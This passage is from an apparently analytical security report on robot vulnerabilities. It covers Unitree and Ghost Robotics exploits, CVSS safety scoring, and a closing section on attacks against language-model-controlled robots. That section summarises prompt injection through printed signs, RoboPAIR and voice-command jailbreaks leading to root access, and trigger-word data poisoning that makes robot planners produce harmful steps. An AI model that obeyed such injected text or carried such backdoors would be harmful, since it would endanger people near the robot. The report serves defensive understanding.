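An infected robot could also attack others. An intruder with root access could use its Bluetooth radio to search for other Unitree robots nearby and repeat the attack on each one. Security researchers call such a flaw wormable, because the infection can spread without a person directing it. Makris and Finisterre argued that this could create a network of hijacked robots, but IEEE Spectrum does not say how many robots they tried it on. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their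 robots. Each new target would need to be within range, with Bluetooth on and the old firmware installed.

The spread could extend beyond one model. All Unitree's robots use firmware that descends from the same code, with one main branch for the G1 humanoid and another for the Go2 quadruped, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, gives the flaw a high severity score of 7.3.

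Makris and Finisterre had tried for months to report the problem privately. They contacted Unitree through LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*. Unitree stopped answering in July. Nine days after publication, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

The researchers also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no reply. Publishing a working attack before owners could install a fix put them at risk, but staying silent would have left them unaware of the weakness when the keys were already online.

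Mayoral-Vilches, who did not take part in publishing UniPwn, advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. The isolated network limits what an intruder can reach through the robot, but only turning off Bluetooth stops this attack. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which would be a problem for a power company that has to keep its warranty.

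### UniBLEed and a cloud service that did not check ownership

By 2026 the G1 had a better design that gave each robot its own Bluetooth key. A robot would still send a locked copy of its key to any Bluetooth device that asked, but only Unitree's cloud service could unlock it. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who spent about three months on the G1, found that the service would unlock the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that the robot belonged to them (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

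With the key, an attacker could use the Wi-Fi set-up commands, where Laflamme found another case of unchecked input. It was a buffer overflow, a type of error programmers have known about for decades. The program reserved a fixed amount of memory for the network details but accepted more data than would fit. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which let him run his own command and gain root access to the computer that controls the G1's walking.

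Laflamme named the research UniBLEed and published it on 27 August 2026. The Bluetooth attack is CVE-2026-76640. He also reported CVE-2026-76639, a flaw in a chat service that did not properly check the names of uploaded files. It gives root access to someone already on the robot's local network. He used information from this network flaw to make the Bluetooth attack reliable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) scores the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) scores the network flaw at 8.7. Both entries cover the G1 EDU, the version for research and education, with firmware up to 1.5.2. Paganini refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree treats the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models. It adds that nobody had confirmed the flaws in Unitree's other robots.

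The evidence that an attack can spread between robots is better than it was for UniPwn, but still limited. Laflamme tested whether one hijacked G1 could attack another, using two robots in one room. The test shows that the method can work, but not how fast an attack would spread through a warehouse with walls, moving robots and different firmware versions. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* shows how the Bluetooth flaw got its score of 7.7. The score counts only harm to the robot under attack, so it leaves out harm to a second robot or a person nearby.

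Laflamme said an intruder with this access could spy through the cameras and microphones, alter the AI models on board, turn off collision detection, or walk the robot off the premises. These conclusions are reasonable given full control of the computer that controls walking, although the published accounts describe no test in which he turned off a safety function. He estimated that the G1 weighs roughly 90 pounds (41 kg), compared with 35 kg on Unitree's specification sheet. The higher weight would raise the energy of a fall by about a sixth.

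This time Unitree cooperated. It added the missing ownership check before Laflamme published, paid him for the findings and worked with him on the verification. He called the collaboration close to ideal. Paganini puts the payments at $5,000, while Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports $6,700.

The ownership check blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, but it did not fix the buffer overflow. At the time of publication, an owner could still get the key to their own G1 from the cloud, according to The Hacker News, and the key would still give access to the overflow. The remaining threat is from people who have or once had legitimate access, such as a contractor, a former employee or the previous customer of a rented robot. Whether a previous customer's copy of the key still works would depend on whether the key changes when the robot changes hands,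 which a buyer should ask Unitree.

Laflamme says firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this himself.

### Unitree's patching record

The dates show some improvement in how Unitree handles reports.

| Disclosure | First report to Unitree | Publication | Unitree's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | December 2023, in a public post | 21 March 2025 | Withdrew the key on 23 March 2025 |
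| UniPwn | April or May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Announced most fixes on 29 September 2025 |
| UniBLEed | May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Added the cloud check in July 2026; released firmware on 1 September |

For the Go1 and UniPwn, Unitree acted only after the researchers had gone public. It withdrew the Go1 key nearly 16 months after the first warning, although that warning was a social media post about a suspicion, which is easy to overlook. For UniBLEed, the most important fix came before publication. Unitree has also paid researchers and answered them, which suggests that it has started to take reports seriously, though three cases are too few to prove a lasting change.

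New flaws have kept appearing. In February, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two that Laflamme and a colleague had found during seven days of work on a Go2 they had bought. One let anyone on the robot's network run programs with full control and no login. The other used altered data in the phone app to attack a later firmware version through the same internal component. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the investigator Benn Jordan ran commands of his choice on a Unitree robot dog using its Wi-Fi password. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another unchecked-input flaw in the Go2, with a score of 9.4 and no known exploitation. Unitree seems to be fixing individual errors faster than it is changing the development practices that produce them.

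NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes a weakness in Unitree's firmware update process that appeared to affect all of the company's products as of 26 February 2026. An attacker could obtain the key material that protects the updates, alter an update and have the robot trust it. The attacker would still have to get the altered file onto the robot, but the weakness is a concern for any site that downloads firmware from anywhere other than Unitree.

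A change to the cloud service protects every customer the same day, whereas a firmware fix protects a robot only once somebody installs it. Isolating robots from the internet, as Mayoral-Vilches advises, stops the telemetry but probably also stops automatic updates, so someone has to take each update to each robot. This is manageable with two robots, but with 50 it requires a schedule and a person responsible for it.

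These findings don't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than other manufacturers'. Researchers study them largely because they are cheap and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. Few people can afford to take apart an expensive industrial quadruped for a week, so a short list of published flaws for such a robot may only mean that few people have looked.

A new public database lists flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics, 127 of its 255 robot records, or about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining robot flaws may have undocumented fixes. A hacker community built the database with help from the security firm VicOne, which presumably benefits from wider concern about robot security.

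### Rooms, radios and fleets in an IT inventory

Suppose a factory adds six G1 humanoids and four Go2 quadrupeds to its IT inventory. Each robot's row lists a serial number, operating system, network address, responsible department and location. The location is "workshop", where the robots charge. Even if every entry were correct, the inventory would omit most of what the Unitree disclosures revealed.

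The robots are kept in the workshop overnight, but during the day one of them might pass through the control room, the server room and a laboratory where staff have to leave their phones at the door. Like a phone, it has a camera and microphones, and it also has lidar. The maintenance planner's laptop in the earlier example was rated for confidentiality based on the drawings on its disk, but a robot that stores nothing sensitive now may film something sensitive later. Its rating should therefore be based on the most restricted room on its route.

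Even if Unitree's account of the telemetry is entirely accurate, an intruder with root access can turn on any feature the company leaves off. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the G1's internal audio, video and lidar streams are unencrypted and that anyone on the same local network segment can receive them. A person could therefore watch through the robot without hacking it, by getting onto its Wi-Fi network.

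Bluetooth traffic goes directly from one radio to another, so a firewall on the company network can't filter or record it. The robot's network address is therefore also misleading because it suggests that traffic reaches the robot through that network. An attacker could be a visitor in the lobby or someone in a parked car, and a robot that patrols the fence would walk into range by itself. After the takeover, the intruder can use the robot's legitimate Wi-Fi connection to look for other computers. AHA! had warned that the Go1 gave an attacker the same access to the internal network as the robot had.

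Many industrial sites block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. This ordinary security measure should have stopped both the Go1's tunnel and the G1's telemetry, but it would have done nothing against UniPwn or UniBLEed. For those, the inventory would need to record whether each robot's Bluetooth is on, who can turn it off, which Unitree account the robot belongs to and who knows that account's password. Laptops have Bluetooth too, but they don't normally let a stranger change their network settings over it, and they can't walk into a stranger's Bluetooth range as a robot can.

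The G1s and Go2s share a code base, and UniPwn affected both, so a second Unitree model is a poor spare for the first when the problem is a software flaw. Listing the robots in ten separate rows also hides this connection. An assessor might assume that nine robots remain if one breaks down, and rate availability as low as the water company did for its laptops because it kept spares. An infection would probably spread most easily in the workshop, where the robots charge side by side, within Bluetooth range of each other and often with nobody watching.

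IT departments are used to shared weaknesses, since a thousand office laptops may run the same version of Windows. They can push an emergency update to all the laptops in an afternoon, scan each one for intruders and wipe those that look suspicious. The owner of a Unitree robot mostly depends on the maker for all this, and an intruder who blocks updates can make the maker's fix useless. While staff investigate, the safest course may be to switch off the whole fleet, which stops ten inspection rounds on the same day.

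A factory could lose its whole fleet even if the robots don't infect each other, so the risk isn't speculative just because spread has been tried on so few machines. One person with a laptop could attack ten robots in turn, or a single mistake in Unitree's cloud could expose all of them together. The worked assessment later in the report quantifies this common-cause failure. A factory that must not miss its inspections needs a backup that doesn't run Unitree's firmware, and the cheapest may be a technician who still knows the route.

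## The Ghost Robotics Vision 60 and what severity scores leave out

The Vision 60 is a rugged quadruped that armed forces and security teams use, according to Modern Robotics. It weighs about 50 kg. Its maker, Ghost Robotics, is American, so a rule based on country of production would not keep it out of a power station. Yet some of its flaws closely resemble those in Unitree's robots. INCIBE has published six flaws in the Vision 60, with severity scores from 7.0 to 9.2 out of 10, but the scores don't take into account that the robot could hurt somebody.

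### Six flaws in two advisories

An operator steers the Vision 60 from a tablet over Wi-Fi or 4G. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) reports that, in the version it covers, the robot did not check who had sent a command and the messages were not encrypted. An attacker could record the tablet's traffic, imitate it and take full control from another computer. The message format builds on MAVLink, a well-documented protocol common on drones, which makes the attack somewhat easier. INCIBE gives the flaw a severity score of 9.2 and lists it as CVE-2025-41108. A CVE is a public identifier for a known security flaw.

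The other two flaws let an attacker onto the robot's internal network. The robot has three network sockets and a USB-C port, and its router accepts any device plugged into them. Someone who reached the robot once could attach a small Wi-Fi access point and connect through it later. The control app also contained the credentials for the robot's Wi-Fi and computer. Once connected, an attacker could read all the robot's data, because its ROS 2 software required no authentication by default.

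INCIBE scores the socket flaw 8.7 and the credentials flaw 7.0, which looks like a mix-up. It rated the credentials flaw as requiring physical access, although the credentials work over Wi-Fi, and the socket flaw as exploitable from a nearby network, although the attacker has to plug something in. Tenable's *CVE-2025-41110* (2025) gives the credentials flaw 8.8 under an older version of CVSS. A security team working through INCIBE's list in order of score would have left what is probably the easier attack until last.

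INCIBE published a second advisory under the same title (2026) on 27 July 2026, covering version 5.5.0 of the app. The first of the three flaws the advisory lists, CVE-2026-12989, lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in. From there an intruder can watch the live camera feeds, steer the robot, manage its satellite positioning and lidar, and send play, pause, stop and emergency-stop commands.

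With CVE-2026-12990, an intruder using a modified copy of the app can join a session while the real operator is working. The operator stays connected and sees nothing unusual. CVE-2026-12991 lets an intruder on the local network place a computer between the operator and the robot, disconnect the operator's controller and stop the operator from regaining control.

The app had a much higher version number by then, but the robot still trusted anyone on its network. INCIBE doesn't say whether version 5.5.0 still contains the Wi-Fi credentials. If it does, needing to be on the robot's Wi-Fi is not much of an obstacle for an attacker.

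### An emergency stop that the intruder can use and the operator may not

Together, the 2026 flaws could make the emergency stop dangerous. An intruder can send the command through the open administration page, while the operator, locked out by the third flaw, may be unable to send it. INCIBE doesn't describe any test that combined the two, or explain how the robot moves when it receives the command. If the stop cuts motor power at once, an intruder watching through the robot's camera could wait until it was on a staircase above someone before sending the command. If the robot sits down first, the intruder could still leave it blocking a doorway.

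A less dramatic attack might be harder to recognise. A patrol robot that stops for no apparent reason twice a week looks unreliable, and staff would probably call a maintenance engineer before calling the security team. They might also send the robot out less often, which would make a burglary easier.

An operator should therefore find out whether the stop command travels through the same app and network as the steering commands. If it does, it won't protect against an intruder on that network. The small separate controller described earlier would protect against one, provided it has its own protected link. An operator can test this by disconnecting the robot's Wi-Fi and checking whether the stop still works.

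### Whether a fix exists

The sources disagree on whether a patch from the maker is available. *Vision 60*, a page on the vulnerability data site vuln.today, states that one is. INCIBE's advisory states that "no solution has been reported at this time", as does the record of CVE-2026-12989 (2026) published by MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE list. The record's link to INCIBE's advisory is tagged "patch", which probably explains the claim on vuln.today, although the advisory offers no patch.

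Modern Robotics reported no fix on 4 December 2026, but it was quoting the July advisory, so this isn't independent confirmation. INCIBE had reported no solution for the 2025 flaws either. Ghost Robotics may have sent its customers an update without announcing it, which would be unsurprising for a military supplier. An owner needs to ask the company which version fixes each flaw, and should assume until then that all six are unfixed.

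An owner can narrow some of the gaps without the company's help by putting locked covers over the sockets, switching off the 4G connection if the job doesn't need it, and keeping other devices off the robot's network. Changing the Wi-Fi password would also help, if the app allows it.

### How CVSS arrives at 8.7

IT departments usually use a flaw's CVSS score to decide how quickly to deal with it. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns the standard. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, divides the ratings into four groups. Base ratings describe properties of the flaw that are the same everywhere, and Threat ratings cover whether anyone is exploiting it. Environmental ratings let an organisation adjust the score for its own site, and Supplemental ratings add context without changing the score. INCIBE's scores for the Vision 60 use only the Base group.

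A string of abbreviations called a vector records the ratings. The one for CVE-2026-12989 contains eleven.

| Rating | Meaning for this flaw |
|---|---|
| AV:A (attack vector: adjacent) | The attacker must be on the robot's own network or close to it |
| AC:L (attack complexity: low) | The attacker has no defences to get around |
| AT:N (attack requirements: none) | The attack doesn't depend on special conditions |
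| PR:N (privileges required: none) | The attacker needs no account on the robot |
| UI:N (user interaction: none) | The attacker doesn't have to trick anyone |
| VC:H, VI:H, VA:H (vulnerable system: high) | The robot suffers a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| SC:N, SI:N, SA:N (subsequent systems: none) | No other system suffers any of these losses |

CVSS 4.0 sorts these ratings into six sets, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains, and gives each set a digit, with 0 the most severe. CVE-2026-12989 gets 1-0-0-2-0-0, with a 1 because the attacker has to be nearby and a 2 because other systems are unaffected. FIRST had experts compare groups of flaws and used their judgements to give every combination of digits a score, which is 8.7 for this one. A final step slightly lowers the score for flaws milder than the worst in their group, but it doesn't change the score here.

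The score is therefore an expert ranking reduced to one number, and very different machines can share it. A security camera with an open administration page on its local network could easily have the same eleven ratings and also score 8.7. An intruder can switch the camera off or watch through it, but can't make it collide with a technician, as they could with the robot.

INCIBE also gives the three 2026 flaws identical impact ratings, although it describes CVE-2026-12990 as allowing only partial interaction with the robot. That flaw scores 7.7 because the attack is harder to carry out. For a site whose guards rely on the robot's video, an intruder who can watch unnoticed for weeks may matter more than one who takes over the controls and reveals the attack.

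### Rescoring the flaw for a robot that works beside people

The last row of the table is the hardest to accept. Both vectors rate effects on other systems as "none", although INCIBE says that CVE-2026-12989 completely compromises the robot's "physical security" and the 2025 advisory warned that a hijacker could damage the robot's surroundings.

One defence of this is that base ratings are supposed to hold for every owner, and INCIBE can't know whether a particular robot patrols an empty fence or a busy workshop. In any case, only the Environmental group offers a safety value, through two ratings called MSI and MSA, which replace the published SI and SA. Setting either to S, for safety, means that the attack could seriously injure or kill someone. MSI covers injuries caused when an attacker makes a system behave wrongly, and MSA covers those caused when a system stops working.

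If a Vision 60 patrols a substation where technicians work near live conductors, an intruder could steer it into a technician, which justifies MSI:S. Sabouri estimates that a fast collision with a robot this heavy could cause severe injury even if the victim isn't knocked into a conductor. The intruder could also drop the robot on a stair or leave it across an escape route, which justifies MSA:S. The operator appends both values to the published vector and changes nothing else. If the substation is empty whenever the robot patrols, H (high) is the better choice, because the robot could wreck equipment but could not injure anyone.

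| Where the robot works | Added to the vector | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified (INCIBE's published score) | Nothing | 8.7 | High |
| Beside live equipment, with nobody near | MSI:H/MSA:H | 9.3 | Critical |
| Beside people and live equipment | MSI:S/MSA:S | 9.8 | Critical |

The second and third scores were calculated by hand using the version 4.0 method, so an operator should check them in an official calculator, such as NVD's, before recording them. The safety values change the fourth digit from 2 to 0, and the combination 1-0-0-0-0-0 scores 9.8. The final adjustment subtracts less than 0.03, which does not change the rounded score.

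According to FIRST's user guide (2023), blank threat and environmental ratings generally default to the highest severity. The published 8.7 is therefore calculated as if attackers were exploiting the flaw, although INCIBE knows of no case. A blank MSI or MSA, however, takes the value of the published SI or SA, which here is "none", so an operator who relies on the defaults gets a score that leaves out possible injuries.

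A rise from 8.7 to 9.8 moves the flaw from high to critical, and many companies have a shorter deadline for installing critical patches, but this flaw has no known patch. The company can keep people away from the robot, limit its speed in a way an intruder can't override, or stop using it. A patching deadline prompts none of these steps. The safety value is also crude, because it is the same for one badly broken leg as for several deaths and includes no estimate of how likely the attack is.

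Another measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. For CVE-2026-12990, vuln.today shows 0.1%. This low score should give a plant little reassurance, because EPSS is based on recorded attacks, mostly on ordinary IT equipment, and hardly anyone records attacks on quadruped robots.

### The safety metric that leaves the score alone

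CVSS 4.0 also has a Safety metric in its Supplemental group, which is easy to confuse with MSI and MSA. A maker or an agency can set it to "present" if exploiting the flaw could seriously injure someone, or to "negligible" if it couldn't. If INCIBE had chosen "present" for CVE-2026-12989, the vector would have been longer but the score would still have been 8.7, because FIRST excludes supplemental ratings from the calculation.

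*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, FIRST's overview of the standard, distinguishes the provider's safety assessment from the consumer's. The maker can warn that a robot is capable of hurting people, but this warning does not change the score, because only the site's operator knows whether anyone stands next to the robot. If the warning did change the score, a robot in a sealed cell at Sellafield would rank as high as one in a corridor.

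The Safety metric warns operators only if somebody sets it, and the MITRE records for CVE-2026-12989, CVE-2026-12990 and CVE-2026-12991 all leave it undefined. INCIBE could reasonably have set it, since a 50 kg robot that a stranger can steer can injure people at almost any workplace. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST presented the safety values as a key improvement for operational technology when it released CVSS 4.0. Yet NVD, the database where many companies get their scores, assesses only Base ratings, and OpenCVE's page on CVE-2026-12989 (2026) shows that NVD has deferred its analysis of this flaw. The operator therefore has to notice that the Safety value is missing and set it.

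### A scoring system made for robots

In 2018, Mayoral-Vilches, who later studied the G1's telemetry, and colleagues proposed an alternative called the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). They adapted it from an earlier version of CVSS and included safety in the main score, with separate levels for danger to the surroundings and danger to people. RVSS also accounted for a flaw's age and its effects on other products that reuse the same software.

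Under RVSS, whoever publishes a flaw has to consider injury when scoring it, so an operator who copies the published score uses a number that partly accounts for injury. But the publisher has to guess where the robot will work. FIRST avoided this problem by letting each site set the safety values.

Hardly anyone seems to use RVSS outside the project that produced it. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) describes a public list of robot flaws that adopted it. In a forum discussion of the database's launch, its defenders argued that robots needed their own severity ratings and that few robotics engineers followed the CVE list. But the flaws added to that list from the database had CVSS scores. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270*, a record generated by the database about well-known default passwords on wheeled robots from the Danish maker MiR, has a CVSS score. INCIBE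 also uses CVSS for legged robots.

Security teams already have software that sorts thousands of flaws by CVSS score, and robot flaws rated on another scale would need separate handling. Since 2023, teams have also been able to add safety to a CVSS score by filling in the MSI and MSA metrics. For an operator with a few robots, this is less work than adopting RVSS and gives a number that the rest of the company understands.

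### What a new database of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened the flaw database mentioned earlier. Modern Robotics reported the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134, including drones and AI software | 79.1% |
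| An attacker can exploit it over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| The group found confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot records | 49.8% |
| The flaw could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 robot records | 31.8% |

The last row is the most useful because it includes a judgement missing from the Vision 60's records. The group estimates that nearly a third of published robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. An operator who has left the safety values blank for every robot on the site has probably missed some of these flaws. The group stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has proved these effects in attacks. Another assessor might well reach a different number, particularly for flaws that only expose a map or a video feed.

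These counts of published flaws are a poor guide to how many working robots are vulnerable, because a flaw counts once whether it affects ten thousand robots or a single laboratory model. The selection also favours robots that researchers can afford. The security firm VicOne may have had a larger part in the project than the "help" that Modern Robotics mentions. A description of the related Robotic Hacking Village on CTFtime, a listing site for hacking competitions, names researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as the organisers. That makes VicOne's commercial interest more relevant, though anyone can check the individual records.

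The 79.1% figure needs the most careful reading because it covers drones and AI software as well as robots, and it combines attacks over the internet with attacks from Wi-Fi or Bluetooth range. Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware, so locking the robot in a room would protect against very few of them. A wide, guarded perimeter could do more by keeping most strangers out of range of a Vision 60's Wi-Fi, but it would not stop commands sent over the robot's 4G connection.

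## Attacks through what the robot sees and is told

The flaws in the Unitree and Ghost Robotics robots came from ordinary software mistakes, such as a missing login or an unchecked input, which programmers know how to fix. If a robot takes orders in words, an attacker may also be able to change what it does by putting up a sign, speaking near it or tampering with the examples used to train its AI model, even while every program on it works as designed.

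### From a sentence to a movement

Many robots that accept instructions in words use a language model as a planner. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement. The model receives the operator's request, a list of the functions it may call, and updates from the robot's sensors. If the operator at the substation types "photograph the oil gauge on transformer 3", the model might reply with a short program that sends the robot to transformer 3, turns it to face the gauge, and takes a picture. Conventional software then picks the route and moves the legs.

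A vision-language-action model controls the robot without first writing a plan. The small open-source model in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), for example, takes images from two cameras, a written instruction and the current joint positions of a robot arm. It returns a short series of new joint positions, which the arm moves through in order. An engineer can read a planner's program before the robot runs it, but could tell little about what the robot is about to do from a list of joint positions.

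Both kinds of model convert pictures and words into numbers of the same form and process them together. Words on a poster and words from the operator therefore arrive as the same sort of data, and nothing reliably marks which the model should follow. A programmer can block commands hidden in Wi-Fi details, as in UniPwn, by restricting the characters allowed in a network name. No equally simple rule works for sentences, because a useful robot has to act on some of the text it sees, such as a notice that a walkway is closed.

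### Written signs that redirect vehicles and drones

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how often a printed sign could change a machine's decision. They tested two models that handle both images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the publicly downloadable InternVL2.5. They used a language model to generate short phrases, then a search program to adjust the colours until one sign worked on as many images as possible. The attacker could query the target model but could not see inside it or touch the vehicle. The researchers also assumed, generously, that the attacker knew the instructions the designers had given the model.

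Three of the tests used more than a hundred images in total. A drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, another drone had to find a particular police car, and a driving program had to decide what to do in traffic. The drone images came from a simulator and the traffic images from an existing collection of street photographs. For a physical test, the team placed a small robot car behind another one, so that the right decision was to stop, and printed a sign telling the rear car to go on. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The team had not used the images in the first three rows to design the signs.

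| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving in traffic | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

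The figures for the real car have margins of up to 18 percentage points. They are rates of wrong decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not rates of collisions. A separate drone simulation included the landing itself. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

In one test on the car, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk that moving forward could cause a crash, but it still recommended doing so because the sign suggested it was safe. The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. Plain black-and-white signs with wording from the same search worked against GPT-4o in 26% of the roof tests and 87% of the police-car tests. An attacker with a marker pen might therefore succeed at some tasks, but one who can test signs on the same model first has much better odds.

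The study's experiments support the claim that a sign can change one of the decisions the program already makes. This is narrower than Recorded Future's interpretation, which is that a message on a stop sign could let an attacker take control of a self-driving car. Changing one decision could still be enough to hurt someone at a substation if the decision is whether a walkway is clear.

GPT-4o was easier to redirect than InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better reading of text. A more capable model is therefore not automatically safer. Both models date from 2024, however, so a robot with a current model could do better or worse.

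### Spoken commands, from RoboPAIR to root access

When Robey and colleagues published RoboPAIR in 2024, it was unclear whether anyone could jailbreak a robot. Jailbreaking means phrasing a request so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. In RoboPAIR, one language model wrote requests, a second rated how harmful the target's reply was, and a third checked that the robot could execute the reply, for up to ten rounds. The team tested it on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and a Unitree Go2 quadruped that used GPT-3.5 and took requests by voice. The success rate was often 100%, on tasks that included running into people and spying on them.

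The attacker in that experiment was the person giving the robot its orders, so letting only trusted operators talk to the robot would have removed most of the danger. An attack that uses a sign works even when the operator is trustworthy. Attackers have also gone from making a robot misbehave to taking over its computer.

The best-known example comes from GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. In late 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm DARKNAVY used a spoken command to take over a Unitree humanoid, then infected other robots through it, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). The flaw was in the built-in AI agent of the robot, which cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200).

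That account is from a blog, but the researchers themselves described similar work at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2025. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that one spoken or typed sentence let them jailbreak the agent on a Unitree humanoid and then gain root access. According to heise's *39C3*, the G1 uses a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions, and the team got it to run system commands with full privileges.

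None of these accounts says how many attempts were made or how often they succeeded, so they show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Unlike the attack using signs, it also has a conventional remedy. Unitree could remove the agent's ability to run system commands as root. If the model could only call functions such as "walk" and "wave", nothing said to it could give an attacker control of the computer.

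Press reports tend to conflate DARKNAVY's demonstrations. heise describes a G1 punching a test dummy on a codeword, but the team had first altered the robot's motion-control software. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and sent it towards a reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that attack as a remote takeover followed by a bypass of the official controller, and didn't mention speech. Both demonstrations are good evidence of what a hijacked humanoid can do to a person nearby, but they provide little evidence about attacks through spoken commands. The spread between robots at GEEKCon probably relied on a radio link, as the Bluetooth takeovers did.

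### Poisoned training data and the stabbed hand

An attacker can also act before the robot arrives on site. Companies usually adapt a general model to a job by training it further on examples, and someone who adds a few bad examples can make the model malfunction when a chosen word or object appears. The Robot Report traces such hidden triggers to BadNets, a 2017 study in which a small pattern made a model mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. BadVLA, presented in 2025, used hidden triggers to alter a robot's movements.

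This research drew press coverage in October 2026 after a presentation at IROS, a large robotics conference. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that a hacked robot had stabbed a "human" hand, and linked the result to humanoids in the home. The underlying paper, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), used an industrial arm on a wheeled base, and both the knife and the hand were toys.

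The attack suits a common arrangement in which many robots share one large language model on a server, and each robot has a small add-on, trained for its own job, that steers the shared model. Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned the add-on's training data without changing the shared model, altering a tenth of the examples for each trigger word. They used 5,000 examples of household tasks and tested seven freely available models. The planners produced the harmful steps 97% to 100% of the time when the request contained a trigger word, and almost never otherwise.

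For the physical demonstration, the team asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The robot's plan was then to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate for this part. The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, as one would expect, but the paper's conclusion that the threat "can be fatal" is extrapolated from a test with a toy knife.

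For a buyer, the more worrying result is that poisoned models can do ordinary work as well as clean ones. Al Nahian and colleagues ran six household tasks in a simulator with clean and poisoned versions of five models, using requests without a trigger. The poisoned version of every model did slightly better on average, so an acceptance test comparing the two versions would have favoured it.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* tested poisoning on a real robot arm that used a vision-language-action model to move a Lego brick. A small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make the arm go to one fixed position whenever a trigger word appeared. With ordinary instructions, it did its job normally. An inspection robot that freezes on command seems a more plausible form of sabotage than one that picks up a knife, and staff would probably mistake the freeze for a fault.

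Both attacks require access to the training data and a way to get the trigger word into a later request. A contractor who prepares the data could have that access. If the plant's software passes work orders to the robot, putting the trigger word in a work order might be enough. Nobody has tried this with industrial tasks, and Al Nahian and colleagues say they used only household tasks because of a lack of public data.

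### Limits enforced outside the model

Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps, but RoboPAIR and later attacks show that it doesn't always work. Some of the same researchers have therefore put a check called RoboGuard between the model and the robot (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

RoboGuard uses a second language model that never receives the user's request, so a user can't manipulate it with a prompt. The robot's designers give this model general rules, such as "do not harm humans", and it combines them with the robot's current map to write precise constraints, for example that the robot must not enter the area where a person is standing. A conventional program then checks each step of the robot's plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that complies.

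In simulation and on a real wheeled Jackal robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under attack from 92.3% to under 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans. It requires running a second model and maintaining a set of rules. Even the lower rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 40 attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Operators should therefore limit the number of attempts and have someone review the blocked ones.

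Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the constraints, but not that the constraints are right. If the map labels a live conductor as a handrail, RoboGuard could approve a plan to touch it. The check should in principle also catch a plan to cut a hand, since it is applied to the plan, whatever word triggered it. Al Nahian and colleagues mention RoboGuard as a possible defence but leave testing defences to future work.

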